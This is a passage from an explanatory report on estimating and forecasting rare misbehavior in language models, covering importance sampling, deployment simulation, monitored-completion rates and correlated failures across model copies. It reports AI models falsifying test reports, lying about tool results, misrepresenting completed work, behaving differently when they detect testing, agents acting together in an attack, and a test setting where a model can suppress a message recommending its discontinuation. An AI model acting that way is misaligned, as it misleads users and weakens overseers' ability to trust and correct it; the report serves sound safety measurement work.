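
Call the model under study the original and the second model the substitute. For any output x, let p(x) be its probability under the original and q(x) its probability under the substitute. Each output that misbehaves gets the weight p(x)/q(x), every other output counts as zero, and the estimate is the average over all n draws from the substitute:

estimated rate = (1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the draws that misbehave

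If the substitute produces an output 1,000 times as often as the original does, giving each occurrence a weight of 1/1,000 corrects for the difference.

Suppose the original model falsifies a test report in 0.001% of runs and the substitute model does so in 10%. In 1,000 runs of the substitute, about 100 reports will be false. Each is weighted by its probability under the original divided by its probability under the substitute, which is about 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001. The weights add up to about 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives an estimated rate of 0.00001, or 0.001%. In 1,000 runs of the original, the developer would have about a 1% chance of seeing a false report. If the weights are nearly equal, the estimate is accurate to within about 10%. Direct sampling of the original would need about 11 million runs to be as accurate.

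The developer can calculate the weights from the probabilities that the two models give to each token, but someone who can only prompt the company's model, without seeing its probabilities, cannot.

The substitute can differ from the original in only part of the text. In the earlier example, the original wrote "skip" with a probability of 0.2%, and 90% of the continuations from there left out the failing test. If a substitute writes "skip" half the time and the original generates the rest, 45% of draws misbehave. Each of these has a weight of 0.002/0.5 = 0.004, because the later tokens have the same probability under both models. The estimate is 0.45 × 0.004 = 0.0018, or 0.18%, which matches the original's actual rate.

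The ideal substitute would produce only misbehavior, with each bad output as likely as it is among the original's failures. Every weight would then equal the rate itself, so a single sample would be enough. But the only exact way to sample from this ideal is to run the original and keep its failures, which requires the many samples that the developer wanted to avoid.

### When the substitute misbehaves in a different way

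Suppose the original falsifies reports in two ways. Once in a million runs it claims that the failing test passed, and nine times in a million it omits the test. The substitute often makes the false claim but almost never omits the test.

| Kind of false report | Rate in the original | Rate in the substitute | Expected number in 1,000 draws | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the test passed | 1 in a million | 10% | 100 | 0.00001 |
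| Leaves the test out | 9 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.001 | 9 |

In 999 tests out of 1,000, the developer sees about 100 false claims and no omissions, and estimates the rate at one in a million, a tenth of the true rate. In the remaining test an omission appears, and its weight of 9 pushes the estimate to about 0.9%, which is 900 times the true rate. These errors cancel on average, so statisticians call the method unbiased, but a developer who runs the test once will almost certainly get too low an estimate. The 100 false claims will also have similar weights, which makes the low estimate look precise.

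If the substitute gives zero probability to an output that the original can produce, even the average estimate is too low. Top-p truncation of the substitute could cause this. Mixing some of the original's probabilities into the substitute's at every token prevents the problem.

If an estimate is never negative and averages no more than the true rate, it will be at least 20 times the true rate in at most 5% of tests. Dividing an importance-sampling estimate by 20 therefore gives a 95% lower bound on the true rate, however poor the substitute distribution is. The method gives no such upper bound, unlike the rule of three, which gives only an upper bound.

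The lower bound depends on the grader's accuracy. In the example with a 10% substitute, the 900 accurate reports have weights of about 1.1 on average. Wrongly flagging one of them would add about 0.11 percentage points to the estimate, more than 100 times the true rate. Before believing a high estimate, a developer should read the flagged outputs with the largest weights.

### From single tokens to whole answers

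Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a version of the problem simple enough that estimates could be checked. They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight sources of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. Each model always picked its most likely next token, and the task was to estimate how often a random input would make it pick a given token.

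"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" found the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each source. It then tested the methods on 256 tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about 65,000 runs of the model, so direct sampling would almost always have produced no instances of the token.

Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling over inputs with a technique they call activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and estimates the chance of the rare token from the tail. Importance sampling was more accurate than either of their two extrapolation methods, and the simpler of those barely improved on guessing the same value for every token.

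They still saw a use for extrapolation, because importance sampling fails if it cannot find any input that triggers the behavior. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into 256 bits that look random. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random gives an estimate of that output's probability, about one in 2^256.

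Each input in this experiment either always produced the token or never did, as in World B, so the chance came entirely from the inputs. The false test report is different because its prompt is fixed and the chance comes from the sampler. Real misbehavior also usually takes many tokens, and Wu and Hilton point out that a developer could easily filter out a single bad one.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, February 2026) applies importance sampling to whole texts from a small model that writes children's stories. The paper fixes a story's opening words and studies continuations with unusually high or low reading ages. It uses a series of substitute distributions rather than one, each favoring extreme reading ages more strongly than the last. This suits qualities that come in degrees, such as reading age. It would be harder to apply to false test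 reports, because there may be no nearly false reports for the intermediate distributions to favor.

Two months later, Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the 313 harmful requests described earlier. For each request, they drew 1,000 answers from a variant of the model that often gave harmful answers. Most of the resulting estimates agreed closely with the rates in 10,000 direct samples. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

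They also estimated how often two models flattered the user or made up facts, using 20 innocent but leading questions for each behavior. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for flattery, the rarer behavior.

Angell and colleagues compared their method with direct sampling only on requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 direct samples. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with rates from about 0.05% to 0.18%. The method also produced much lower estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. At that rate, direct sampling would produce about one failure per 200 billion samples. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same request was zero, which cannot be exactly right at temperature 1 without truncation. It probably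 means that the original model was very unlikely to write any of the harmful answers sampled from the substitute.

### Extrapolating along a path between two models

Another method, which avoids weights, mixes the scores that the original model gives each token with those from a variant in which the misbehavior is common. The closer a blend is to the original, the less often it misbehaves. The developer measures the rate in blends that misbehave often enough to count, then extrapolates the trend to the original.

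Suppose the rate is 10% a quarter of the way from the variant to the original, 1% halfway and 0.1% at three quarters. The logarithm of the rate falls in a straight line, so the forecast for the original is 0.01%. A few thousand runs would be enough to roughly measure the three higher rates.

A 2026 experiment tested the extrapolation on Qwen3-4B, a small model, using HarmBench requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. Researchers ran each request 100,000 times to find which ones ever produced a harmful answer. The extrapolation separated these requests from the rest as well as direct sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer runs, and did better than importance sampling with the same variant.

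Separating the two groups only requires ranking requests roughly by risk, so a method that estimated every rate ten times too low could still score perfectly. The researchers observed the straight line in one model, and no theory guarantees it in others. The method also has the same weakness as importance sampling. If the variant made false claims common but left omissions as rare as before, the line would reflect the false claims and miss the omissions, which account for most of the original's failures.

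### Whether it is worse to guess too low or too high

A comparison of methods depends on how it scores their errors. Wu and Hilton divided the true rate by the estimate to get a ratio r, and used r − ln r − 1 as the penalty. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. They avoided infinite penalties by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a developer testing a real model would not know.

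*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July 2026, replaces this with a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. Its experiments reused Wu and Hilton's models and inputs. Importance sampling often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it never sampled an input that triggered them. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

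The same work introduces a third method, which splits a rare event into stages. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before. At each stage, the method keeps the cases closest to producing the token and makes new ones from them, working with the model's internal numbers instead of text. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method was best on two of the three models and tied on the other. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, the older extrapolation method did better because it tends to overestimate.

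A developer would usually prefer the method that overestimates rates when deciding whether to release a model. The more accurate method would be better for choosing which of 500 rare faults to investigate first, since overestimates would waste effort on faults that hardly ever occur.

The rarest results need caution whichever score is used. If a behavior occurs once in a billion inputs, even 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four occurrences, so the measured rate treated as the truth could easily be off by half.

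### A billion labeled answers

In *PosteriorBench* (November 2026), Xun, Johnson and colleagues tested how closely substitutes match the original model's rare behavior. They sampled 50 million answers of up to 50 tokens to each of 20 real user prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. They labeled all billion answers for seven behaviors that a program can recognize, such as using a swear word, mentioning goblins or including a Chinese character. They then chose 21 combinations of prompt and behavior with rates from one in 100,000 to one in ten.

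For each combination they had hundreds of genuine examples to compare with a substitute's. They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each genuine example, this takes the natural logarithm of its share of the original's failures divided by its share of the substitute's, then averages the results. A perfect match scores 0. Sourav Chatterjee and Persi Diaconis showed in 2018 that, under mild conditions, importance sampling needs roughly this many draws:

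draws needed = e^(divergence) / (share of the substitute's outputs that misbehave)

With fewer draws, the estimate will probably be too low.

When asked what "get sandbagged" means, the original model used a swear word about once in 18,000 answers. A substitute that learned from genuine examples had a divergence of 3.1. Since Xun and colleagues required every substitute to misbehave at least 10% of the time, about 220 draws would be enough to estimate the rate. A substitute that took much less compute had a divergence of 25.1, so the formula gives at least 80 billion draws, and sampling the original directly would be far quicker.

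However, the better substitute took about 3.7 million runs to build. The same number of direct runs would have produced about 208 swear words, enough to estimate the rate to within about 7%. A faithful substitute can still be useful for other purposes, such as collecting many examples to read.

The pattern was similar across the 21 combinations. Low-compute methods stopped improving after about 100,000 runs, and learning from genuine examples caught up with them only after about a million. Xun and colleagues found no method that was both low-compute and faithful. With 960 draws per estimate, the best low-compute methods were typically wrong by a factor of 20 to 90, and the most accurate method by a factor of about four. Blending the original back into its substitutes reduced that method's error to a factor of a little over three. Among substitutes that needed fewer than 960 draws according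 to the formula, the median estimate was only about 7% too low. The others mostly underestimated the rate, and the error grew with the number of draws they needed.

These results qualify those of Angell and colleagues but don't contradict them. Xun and colleagues adapted the same type of substitute to their benchmark, and it misbehaved often enough on 12 of the 21 combinations and never on the other nine. Whether the substitute worked depended more on the behavior than on how rare it was. It always worked for swear words and Chinese characters and always failed for goblins. A developer who gets good estimates for harmful answers therefore can't assume that the same technique will work for false test reports.

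Longer answers are harder because the divergence adds up over tokens. If a substitute differed from the original by only 0.05 per token, the divergence would be 15 after 300 tokens, and e^15 is about 3.3 million. Xun and colleagues also tested the methods on two behaviors that only a language model could judge, in answers of up to 2,048 tokens. Every method did worse on these than on the main benchmark, although both behaviors occurred more than once in 5,000 answers. For a false report at the end of an hour-long task, the divergence would probably be larger still.

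### What a low estimate means

With a faithful substitute, a developer can use importance sampling to estimate the failure rate for a stated prompt and settings, even if the original model has never failed. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the rule of three cannot distinguish a rate of 1 in 5,000 from one of 1 in 5 million, but importance sampling can. It reduces the error in the estimate without making the model's outputs any less random.

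The estimate covers only the wording the developer tested. Phi-4's estimated rate of 5 in a trillion rose to 0.15%, about 300 million times higher, when the request was instead for ways to "belittle someone based on their gender".

An accurate rate also does not explain why the behavior occurs at that rate. In the SHA-256 example, anyone can calculate the chance of a given result, although nothing in the function favors it.

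Wu and Hilton suggest that a rate alone could be informative for a model that behaves well only while it detects signs of testing. A developer might sample from a range of inputs wide enough to include any situation the model could meet in use, and estimate the chance of a catastrophe. To prevent false alarms, Wu and Hilton say, the definition of catastrophe would have to be so strict that the model could not trigger it "by accident". That is conceivable when the model always picks its most likely token, because an output that never ranks first has a probability of exactly zero. With random sampling and no truncation, every output has some chance of appearing, so a positive estimate can't rule out an accident.

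If a behavior is common in the substitute, it doesn't follow that the original is disposed to it. Someone who saws halfway through a steel bar can then snap it by hand, but this doesn't show that the uncut bar was fragile. In the swearing example, one of the original's rare answers was an ordinary definition that included a swear word in a list of similar phrases, while one of the substitute's answers opened by swearing at the user. A developer who read only the substitute's answers might be misled into thinking that the original has a hidden tendency to abuse people.

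Reweighting answers sampled from a substitute model corrects how much they count toward the estimated rate, but it doesn't make them evidence of what the original model is like. For those who hold that a disposition needs a causal basis, it matters whether the cause of the misbehavior in the substitute also operates in the original. The two models could share a cause, or the change that made the behavior common in the substitute could have introduced a new one, and the estimated rate might be the same in both cases.

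## From a rate per sample to events in deployment

Importance sampling can estimate failure rates too low for ordinary tests to reveal. Whether such a rate is negligible depends on how much people use the model. A failure that occurs once in a million runs will probably never happen if people run the model a thousand times a month, but it will happen about a thousand times a month if they run it a billion times.

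### Expected failures and the chance of at least one

If a model misbehaves at a per-sample rate p and people run it N times, the expected number of failures is

N × p

If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^N

When p, the chance that a sample fails, is small, the chance of at least one failure in N independent samples is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), so it depends almost entirely on the expected number of failures, Np. It is 63% when one failure is expected, 95% when three are and 99.995% when ten are. The 95% figure is the basis of the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper confidence bound on p at about 3/N when N samples contain no failures.

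The table gives the expected number of failures, with the chance of at least one in parentheses where it is below 99%.

| Rate | 1 million uses | 10 million uses | 100 million uses | 1 billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (0.01%) | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 (63%) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 (10%) | 1 (63%) | 10 | 100 |
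| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 (1%) | 0.1 (10%) | 1 (63%) | 10 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 (0.1%) | 0.01 (1%) | 0.1 (10%) | 1 (63%) |

If the runs are independent, the number of failures typically differs from the expected number by about the square root of the expected number. When 100 failures are expected, the count falls between roughly 80 and 120 about 95% of the time.

The rate p has to be the average over the prompts that users send. If the misbehavior occurs only on a few kinds of prompt and the test set omits them, the forecast will be zero no matter how many people use the model.

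### What a clean test leaves open

After n clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, so the bound on the expected number of failures in N uses is about

3N/n

If a model passes all 10,000 of its tests, 30,000 failures over 100 million uses of a product would still be consistent with that result. Lowering the bound from 30,000 expected failures to one would take 300 million tests without a failure, three times the product's total use.

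Forecasting failures in deployment requires a prior, so the bound alone is not a forecast. In the earlier example, Maya thought models vary moderately around an average rate, while Tom thought most models almost never misreport and a few do so often. After 10,000 runs without a failure, Maya estimates a rate of 1 in 11,000, which implies about 9,100 failures in 100 million uses. Tom estimates 1 in 101,000, which implies about 990.

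Maya and Tom disagree more than these averages suggest. The chance that 100 million uses bring no failures is about 1 in 9,000 under Maya's prior and 40% under Tom's. Tom thinks the model is probably one of the many with a tiny failure rate, but he leaves some probability that it is one of the bad ones. That possibility raises his average because a bad model would produce thousands of failures. Tom and Maya would therefore plan differently for the same release.

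### A day of messages to ChatGPT

OpenAI's economists counted an average of 2.627 billion ChatGPT messages a day in the week to June 26, 2025 (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025). The count covers the Free, Plus and Pro plans but not business customers. A message normally gets one reply, so ChatGPT generated roughly as many samples each day.

At that volume, a misbehavior with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would occur about 263,000 times a day. At 1 in a million it would occur about 2,600 times, and at 1 in 10 million about 260 times. Even at 1 in a billion, it would occur two or three times on an average day, and about one day in 14 would pass without it. These figures indicate only the scale, because several models answered these messages and no single rate applied to all of them.

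ChatGPT's daily message total is probably higher today. Its weekly users rose from about 700 million in July 2025 to more than 1.2 billion by December 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Bloomberg. If each user still sent as many messages as in 2025, the daily total would be about 4.5 billion. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first. That would raise the total further, although an influx of new users would lower the average per user.

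### Replaying real conversations with a new model

To use these formulas before a release, a developer needs the average rate over prompts that users have not yet sent. OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation, uses people's conversations with the previous model as a stand-in for those prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and how well it forecast three releases of the models behind ChatGPT.

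The procedure picks a user's message at random from recent conversations with identifying details removed. It deletes the old model's reply and everything after it, and has the new model reply instead. A language model then grades the new reply for each kind of misbehavior. The share of replies it flags for each kind is the forecast rate. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real replies, which shows how accurate the forecast was.

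The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI used these mainly to check the forecasts for that model. The rest were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, about 200,000 each. All the conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded business accounts, API use and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts give little information about those kinds of use.

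Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine concern dishonest or unhelpful conduct. The two closest to the false test report are "lying about tools" (misstating or inventing tool results) and "misrepresenting work completion" (claiming to have finished an unfinished task). The table gives GPT-5.4's rates for five of the categories, in flagged replies per 100,000.

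| Category | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's rate in use | GPT-5.2's rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 281.2 | 259.1 | 256.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

Graders flagged about one reply in 390 for misrepresenting completed work, roughly 26 times the rate in the developer's log. The method's clearest success was its forecast for lying about tools, where the rate more than tripled between the two models and the simulation predicted almost exactly that increase.

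### How good the forecasts were

The researchers first tested whether the simulation could predict if a misbehavior would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that had provoked misbehavior before. Thirteen rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the existing tests correctly predicted 7.

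With only 13 changes, 12 correct predictions are compatible with a long-run accuracy anywhere from 64% to nearly 100%, by the Clopper–Pearson method. Nine of the 13 changes also came from earlier releases, so the researchers made those forecasts after the fact. The only miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, which the simulation predicted would fall but which rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing tests in 16.

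They also compared the forecast rates with the real ones. Across 60 pairs (20 categories for each of three models), the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would mean that all the points lay on a straight line, which could happen even if every forecast were ten times too low. The 0.91 overstates the method's accuracy because the categories differ in frequency by a factor of more than 100, so anyone who knows which kinds of misbehavior are common will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

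The typical error is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and worst errors of roughly ten times that.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. In a billion replies, the forecast rate would produce 17,000 incidents and the real rate 352,000.

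To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4. This kept the model and the mix of prompts the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment. That gap accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the gap arose mainly because their sampling software differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since changed it. The same weights had a much higher rate in the product than in the laboratory, which supports the view that a rate is a property of the whole system.

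### The simple forecast it did not beat

The simplest forecast is that GPT-5.4 will misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 did. The researchers scored this forecast and the simulation's by the probability each gave to the counts they later observed. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but worse on average, and a statistical test gave no evidence that it was the better method (p = 0.66).

Williams and colleagues explain this partly by noting that GPT-5.4 resembled GPT-5.2 in many categories, which makes a forecast of no change hard to beat. The simulation beat that forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in three of the other nine. This defense is reasonable but incomplete, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong about the ones that do. Still, the simulation caught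 the tripling in false claims about tools, which a developer who assumed no change would have missed.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 deserve more trust than the retrospective ones, with some reservations. The researchers registered them publicly before the release, then improved the software and registered new forecasts after the release, before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. They later corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures. One was the rate of fabricated facts in GPT-5.2, which had been entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7 and made the simulation look better than it was.

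A further experiment tested how realistic the simulated conversations were. When asked to judge whether a conversation was a test, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would therefore have little opportunity to do so in the simulation.

Software agents are harder to simulate, because their actions depend on files and websites that have since changed. A second model imitated the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. When the imitating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of past responses and read-only network access, another model correctly identified the real session only about half the time.

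Outsiders have no access to OpenAI's logs, so the researchers also tried using 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum used. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough to separate common problems from rare ones.

### Where the 0.003% threshold comes from

Before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in 0.003% or more of its ChatGPT replies, a threshold they derived from the size of their sample.

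They assumed that their automated audit would notice a new behavior if the sample contained at least ten examples of it. A behavior that should appear ten times on average will often appear fewer than ten times by chance, so the expected number has to be higher. They also allowed for up to ten new behaviors at once and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. A behavior must appear 20 times on average for the chance of fewer than ten examples to fall to 0.5%. With about 700,000 sampled replies, the threshold is

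20/700,000 ≈ 0.0029%, or 1 in 35,000

The rule of three would give 3/700,000, or about 1 in 233,000. The threshold is nearly seven times as high because it requires ten examples instead of one and covers ten behaviors at once.

The audit found no new behavior in GPT-5.4, as predicted, but the weakest part of the derivation is the assumption that the audit never misses a behavior with ten examples. If it recognized only a third of the examples, the threshold would triple to about 0.009%. The only evidence for its sensitivity is that, in a simulation, it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where the behavior first appeared. Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence, since calculator hacking was fairly common.

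A behavior just below the threshold would appear about 75,000 times a day if it occurred at the same rate across all 2.6 billion daily messages.

OpenAI does not expect its forecasts to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. This limit probably comes from the sample size, since OpenAI sampled about 200,000 conversations from each earlier model, and a behavior at that rate would appear in them once on average. Williams and colleagues add that a catastrophic failure that occurs in one in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. The chance of seeing at least one would be about 10%. A product with a billion conversations would have about 100 such failures.

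They suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and then correct for the imbalance, as importance sampling does. This method would not reveal a failure that depends on a new feature, because the old conversations contain no examples of people using the feature.

### Per reply, per conversation, per opportunity

OpenAI's limit of 1 in 200,000 is per message and its example limit of 1 in 10 million is per conversation, so the two cannot appear in the same table without a conversion.

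Suppose a conversation has ten replies and the model makes a false claim in 0.01% of replies. If the false claims are independent, about 0.1% of conversations contain one. But a model that has made a false claim tends to stand by it in later replies. If each affected conversation contained five false replies, the same rate per reply would affect only 0.02% of conversations. The rate per reply is useful for estimating how many false statements people read, but the rate per conversation is better for estimating how many people the model misleads.

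The denominator also affects how much weight each user gets. Williams and colleagues sampled messages at random, so a conversation with 50 messages was 50 times as likely to enter the sample as a conversation with one.

A rate per opportunity counts only the cases in which the misbehavior was possible. A model can report that a failing test passed only when a test has failed. If 2% of the developer's runs include a failing test, a false report in one run in 10,000 is a false report in one opportunity in 200. A second developer whose tests fail half as often would see half as many false reports from the same model. This denominator comes closest to what philosophers mean by a disposition, since it fixes the conditions under which the response could occur. Its drawback is that someone has to decide what counts as an opportunity. That is easy for a failing test but much harder for flattery,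 which could occur in almost any reply.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives one rate of misbehavior as "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". A completion is usually one response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds in one task. If a task took 200 completions and each had an independent 0.01% chance of misbehavior, about 2% of tasks would include misbehavior. If the misbehavior clustered in a few tasks, the share would be smaller.

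"Monitored" restricts the claim to outputs that a monitor examined. If the monitor catches half of the cases, a flagged rate of 0.01% implies a true rate of 0.02%. "Fewer than" makes the figure only an upper limit. A million monitored completions could include up to 100 cases, and 100 million could include up to 10,000.

### Why copies of a model fail together

A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, each with its own random numbers. If they all receive the same prompt, their outputs are independent samples. But across a deployment, the copies share their weights and usually their system prompt, tools and filters, so a change to any of these that makes one copy more likely to fail does the same to the others.

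The expected number of failures is still N × p, because averages add whether or not the events are independent. But dependence changes how the failures are distributed. Suppose a million runs each have a one in a million chance of failure. If they are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, and there will very rarely be more than five. Now suppose the runs come in 1,000 batches of 1,000, and all the runs in a batch fail together because they depend on the same faulty web page. The expected number is still one, but the chance of any failure is now only 0.1%, and if there is one, at least 1,000 runs fail.

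When each harm is small, 1,000 copies of a model failing at once may be as bad as 1,000 separate failures. If the copies controlled parts of one company's payment system, failing at once could be far worse, because separate failures leave time to notice the problem and correct it.

Dependence also weakens checks that use one copy to monitor another. Butler and Finelli made a similar argument about majority voting among separately written programs. If three copies each approve a false report one time in 10,000, and their errors are independent, at least two will approve it about three times in 100 million. If a shared cause always makes them err together, a majority vote will approve it as often as a single copy would.

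Copies that exchange messages are also linked because one copy's output becomes part of another's prompt. According to the testing organization METR, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part together in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, so counting them as 700 independent failures would be a mistake.

Variation over time is one sign of a shared cause. If a service expects 100 independent failures a day, a day with 300 is practically impossible by chance and suggests that something changed for many users at once. Williams and colleagues found that a single model's misbehavior rates often varied more from week to week than they changed between one model and the next. Some of that may be sampling error, and OpenAI also updated its system prompts during those weeks. Either way, a rate measured in one week may not hold in the next.

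### Harm does not depend on the cause

A false test report that leads someone to release broken software does the same harm whether it began with a stray token or with a tendency to hide failures. The expected harm is the number of uses times the failure rate times the average harm per failure, so calculating it doesn't require knowing whether the model has a disposition to fail. A company that expects 30,000 false reports has a reason to add safeguards, even if philosophers would deny that the model is disposed to misreport.

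Comparing assistants by total incidents can also mislead, because an assistant with ten times as many users as its rival will have ten times as many incidents at the same rate. The total matters for deciding how much to spend on safeguards, but only the rate shows which assistant is more reliable. What people would use instead of the model also matters, because a hundred million reports written by people would contain false ones too.

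The cause matters again when someone uses N × p to forecast, because the forecast holds only if p stays the same. If a model tends to misbehave whenever a test fails, its overall rate of misbehavior will rise as more people use it for programming. A failure that depends on one old web page may stop when the page disappears. The forecasting error on calculator hacking shows how much a rate can change even when the weights stay the same.

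### One incident among billions of replies

Scale makes rare misbehavior matter more, but it also makes an isolated incident weaker evidence about the model. Suppose a user posts a screenshot in which an assistant that handles 2.6 billion messages a day reports that a failing test passed. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 messages, at least one such reply that day would be practically certain. At 1 in 100 million, about 26 would be expected, so at least one would still be practically certain. The likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1, so the screenshot doesn't help distinguish the two rates, even though they differ by a factor of 10,000.

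The same failure in the developer's test was much stronger evidence against very low rates, because the test had only 10,000 runs. At 2.6 billion messages a day, a single incident in a year would rule out only rates below about 1 in 38 trillion by the Clopper–Pearson method.

Incidents that reach the public are also a selected sample. People post the strangest replies and ignore thousands of ordinary ones, and some models have more users looking for strange replies than others. One would therefore expect to see a striking example from any widely used model, even one whose rate of misbehavior is extremely low.

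This argument has limits, because a year at that volume produces about a trillion replies, far too few for a coherent 300-token report to arise from a series of independent accidents. The incident is therefore still evidence that the model has some more likely way of producing that output, but it doesn't show what starts that process.

Several incidents are better evidence than one if we know how many replies they came from. If one assistant made 20 false reports and another made 2,000 with the same traffic, that would be good evidence that the second is more prone to them, provided that users looked equally hard. What the incidents have in common also matters. If 100 false reports all came from long tasks in which a test had failed repeatedly, stray words would be a poor explanation, because stray words should turn up about as often in long tasks where the tests had failed only once.

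## Tests that separate a tendency from an accident

A developer who can run the model can change the prompt, the incentives or the text so far and see whether the misbehavior changes, while one who only reads logs has to wait for incidents and look for what they have in common. Here, a tendency is a feature of the weights that specifically raises the probability of false test reports, as the causal-basis position requires of a disposition. An accident is a chance draw in sampling that happened to lead to a false report. The two explanations predict different results in five kinds of test, but each test has a confound, another factor that could produce the same result.

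### Rewording the prompt

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare a single misbehavior to a tennis player's bad line call. A player who calls a serve out when it was in may be cheating or mistaken. One bad call isn't enough to tell which, but a pattern of them might be.

A tendency to hide failures should persist when the prompt is reworded. If the developer asks for the same test report in ten different ways and runs each version 100,000 times, a tendency with a rate of 1 in 10,000 should produce about ten false reports per version. An accident may depend on particular words. Suppose the original prompt told the model to "skip the slow tests", which made "skip" slightly more likely later in its output. Versions with that phrase would then produce about ten false reports each, and the others almost none.

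A model can still have a tendency to misbehave even if how often it does so varies widely with the wording of a request. The request about xenophobic attitudes almost never drew harmful answers in its original wording but drew them nearly half the time in another, and a model that complies that often surely has some tendency to comply. Similar rates across wordings can also come from accidents, if the model has a small chance of error at many points in a run and none of those errors depends on a particular phrase.

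When the error rate doesn't settle the question, the direction of the errors can help. A tennis player with poor eyesight will sometimes make bad calls that favor the opponent, while a cheat's bad calls will mostly favor the cheat. So the developer could also run versions in which every test passes, and count how often the model reports a failure. If accidents were equally likely to go either way, the chance that ten accidental errors would all hide failures would be 1 in 1,024. But if the training text contains far more reports of passing tests than of failing ones, a slip will usually produce "passed" even without any tendency to hide failures. The developer could measure that bias by having the model copy out lists of results with nothing at stake.

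### Changing the incentives

If a model tends to hide failures, it might do so more often when hiding them is more useful, such as when the user says that a failing test will delay a launch. It might do so less often when the user says that a colleague will check the log. If the model hides failures only by accident, the rate should be the same in both cases. Similarly, a tennis player who cheats would probably make more bad calls on important points, while one with poor eyesight would not.

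The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has applied this idea to many models at once. For *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built 11 simulated work settings in which a model could engage in unsanctioned behavior, meaning it could act on its own in ways that break norms or go against people's intentions. In one setting, the model sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the model. In another, it can fail to send a user's email opposing a purchase of computer chips.

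The researchers varied 12 factors and called six of them strategic, because these should matter to a model that misbehaves to achieve something.

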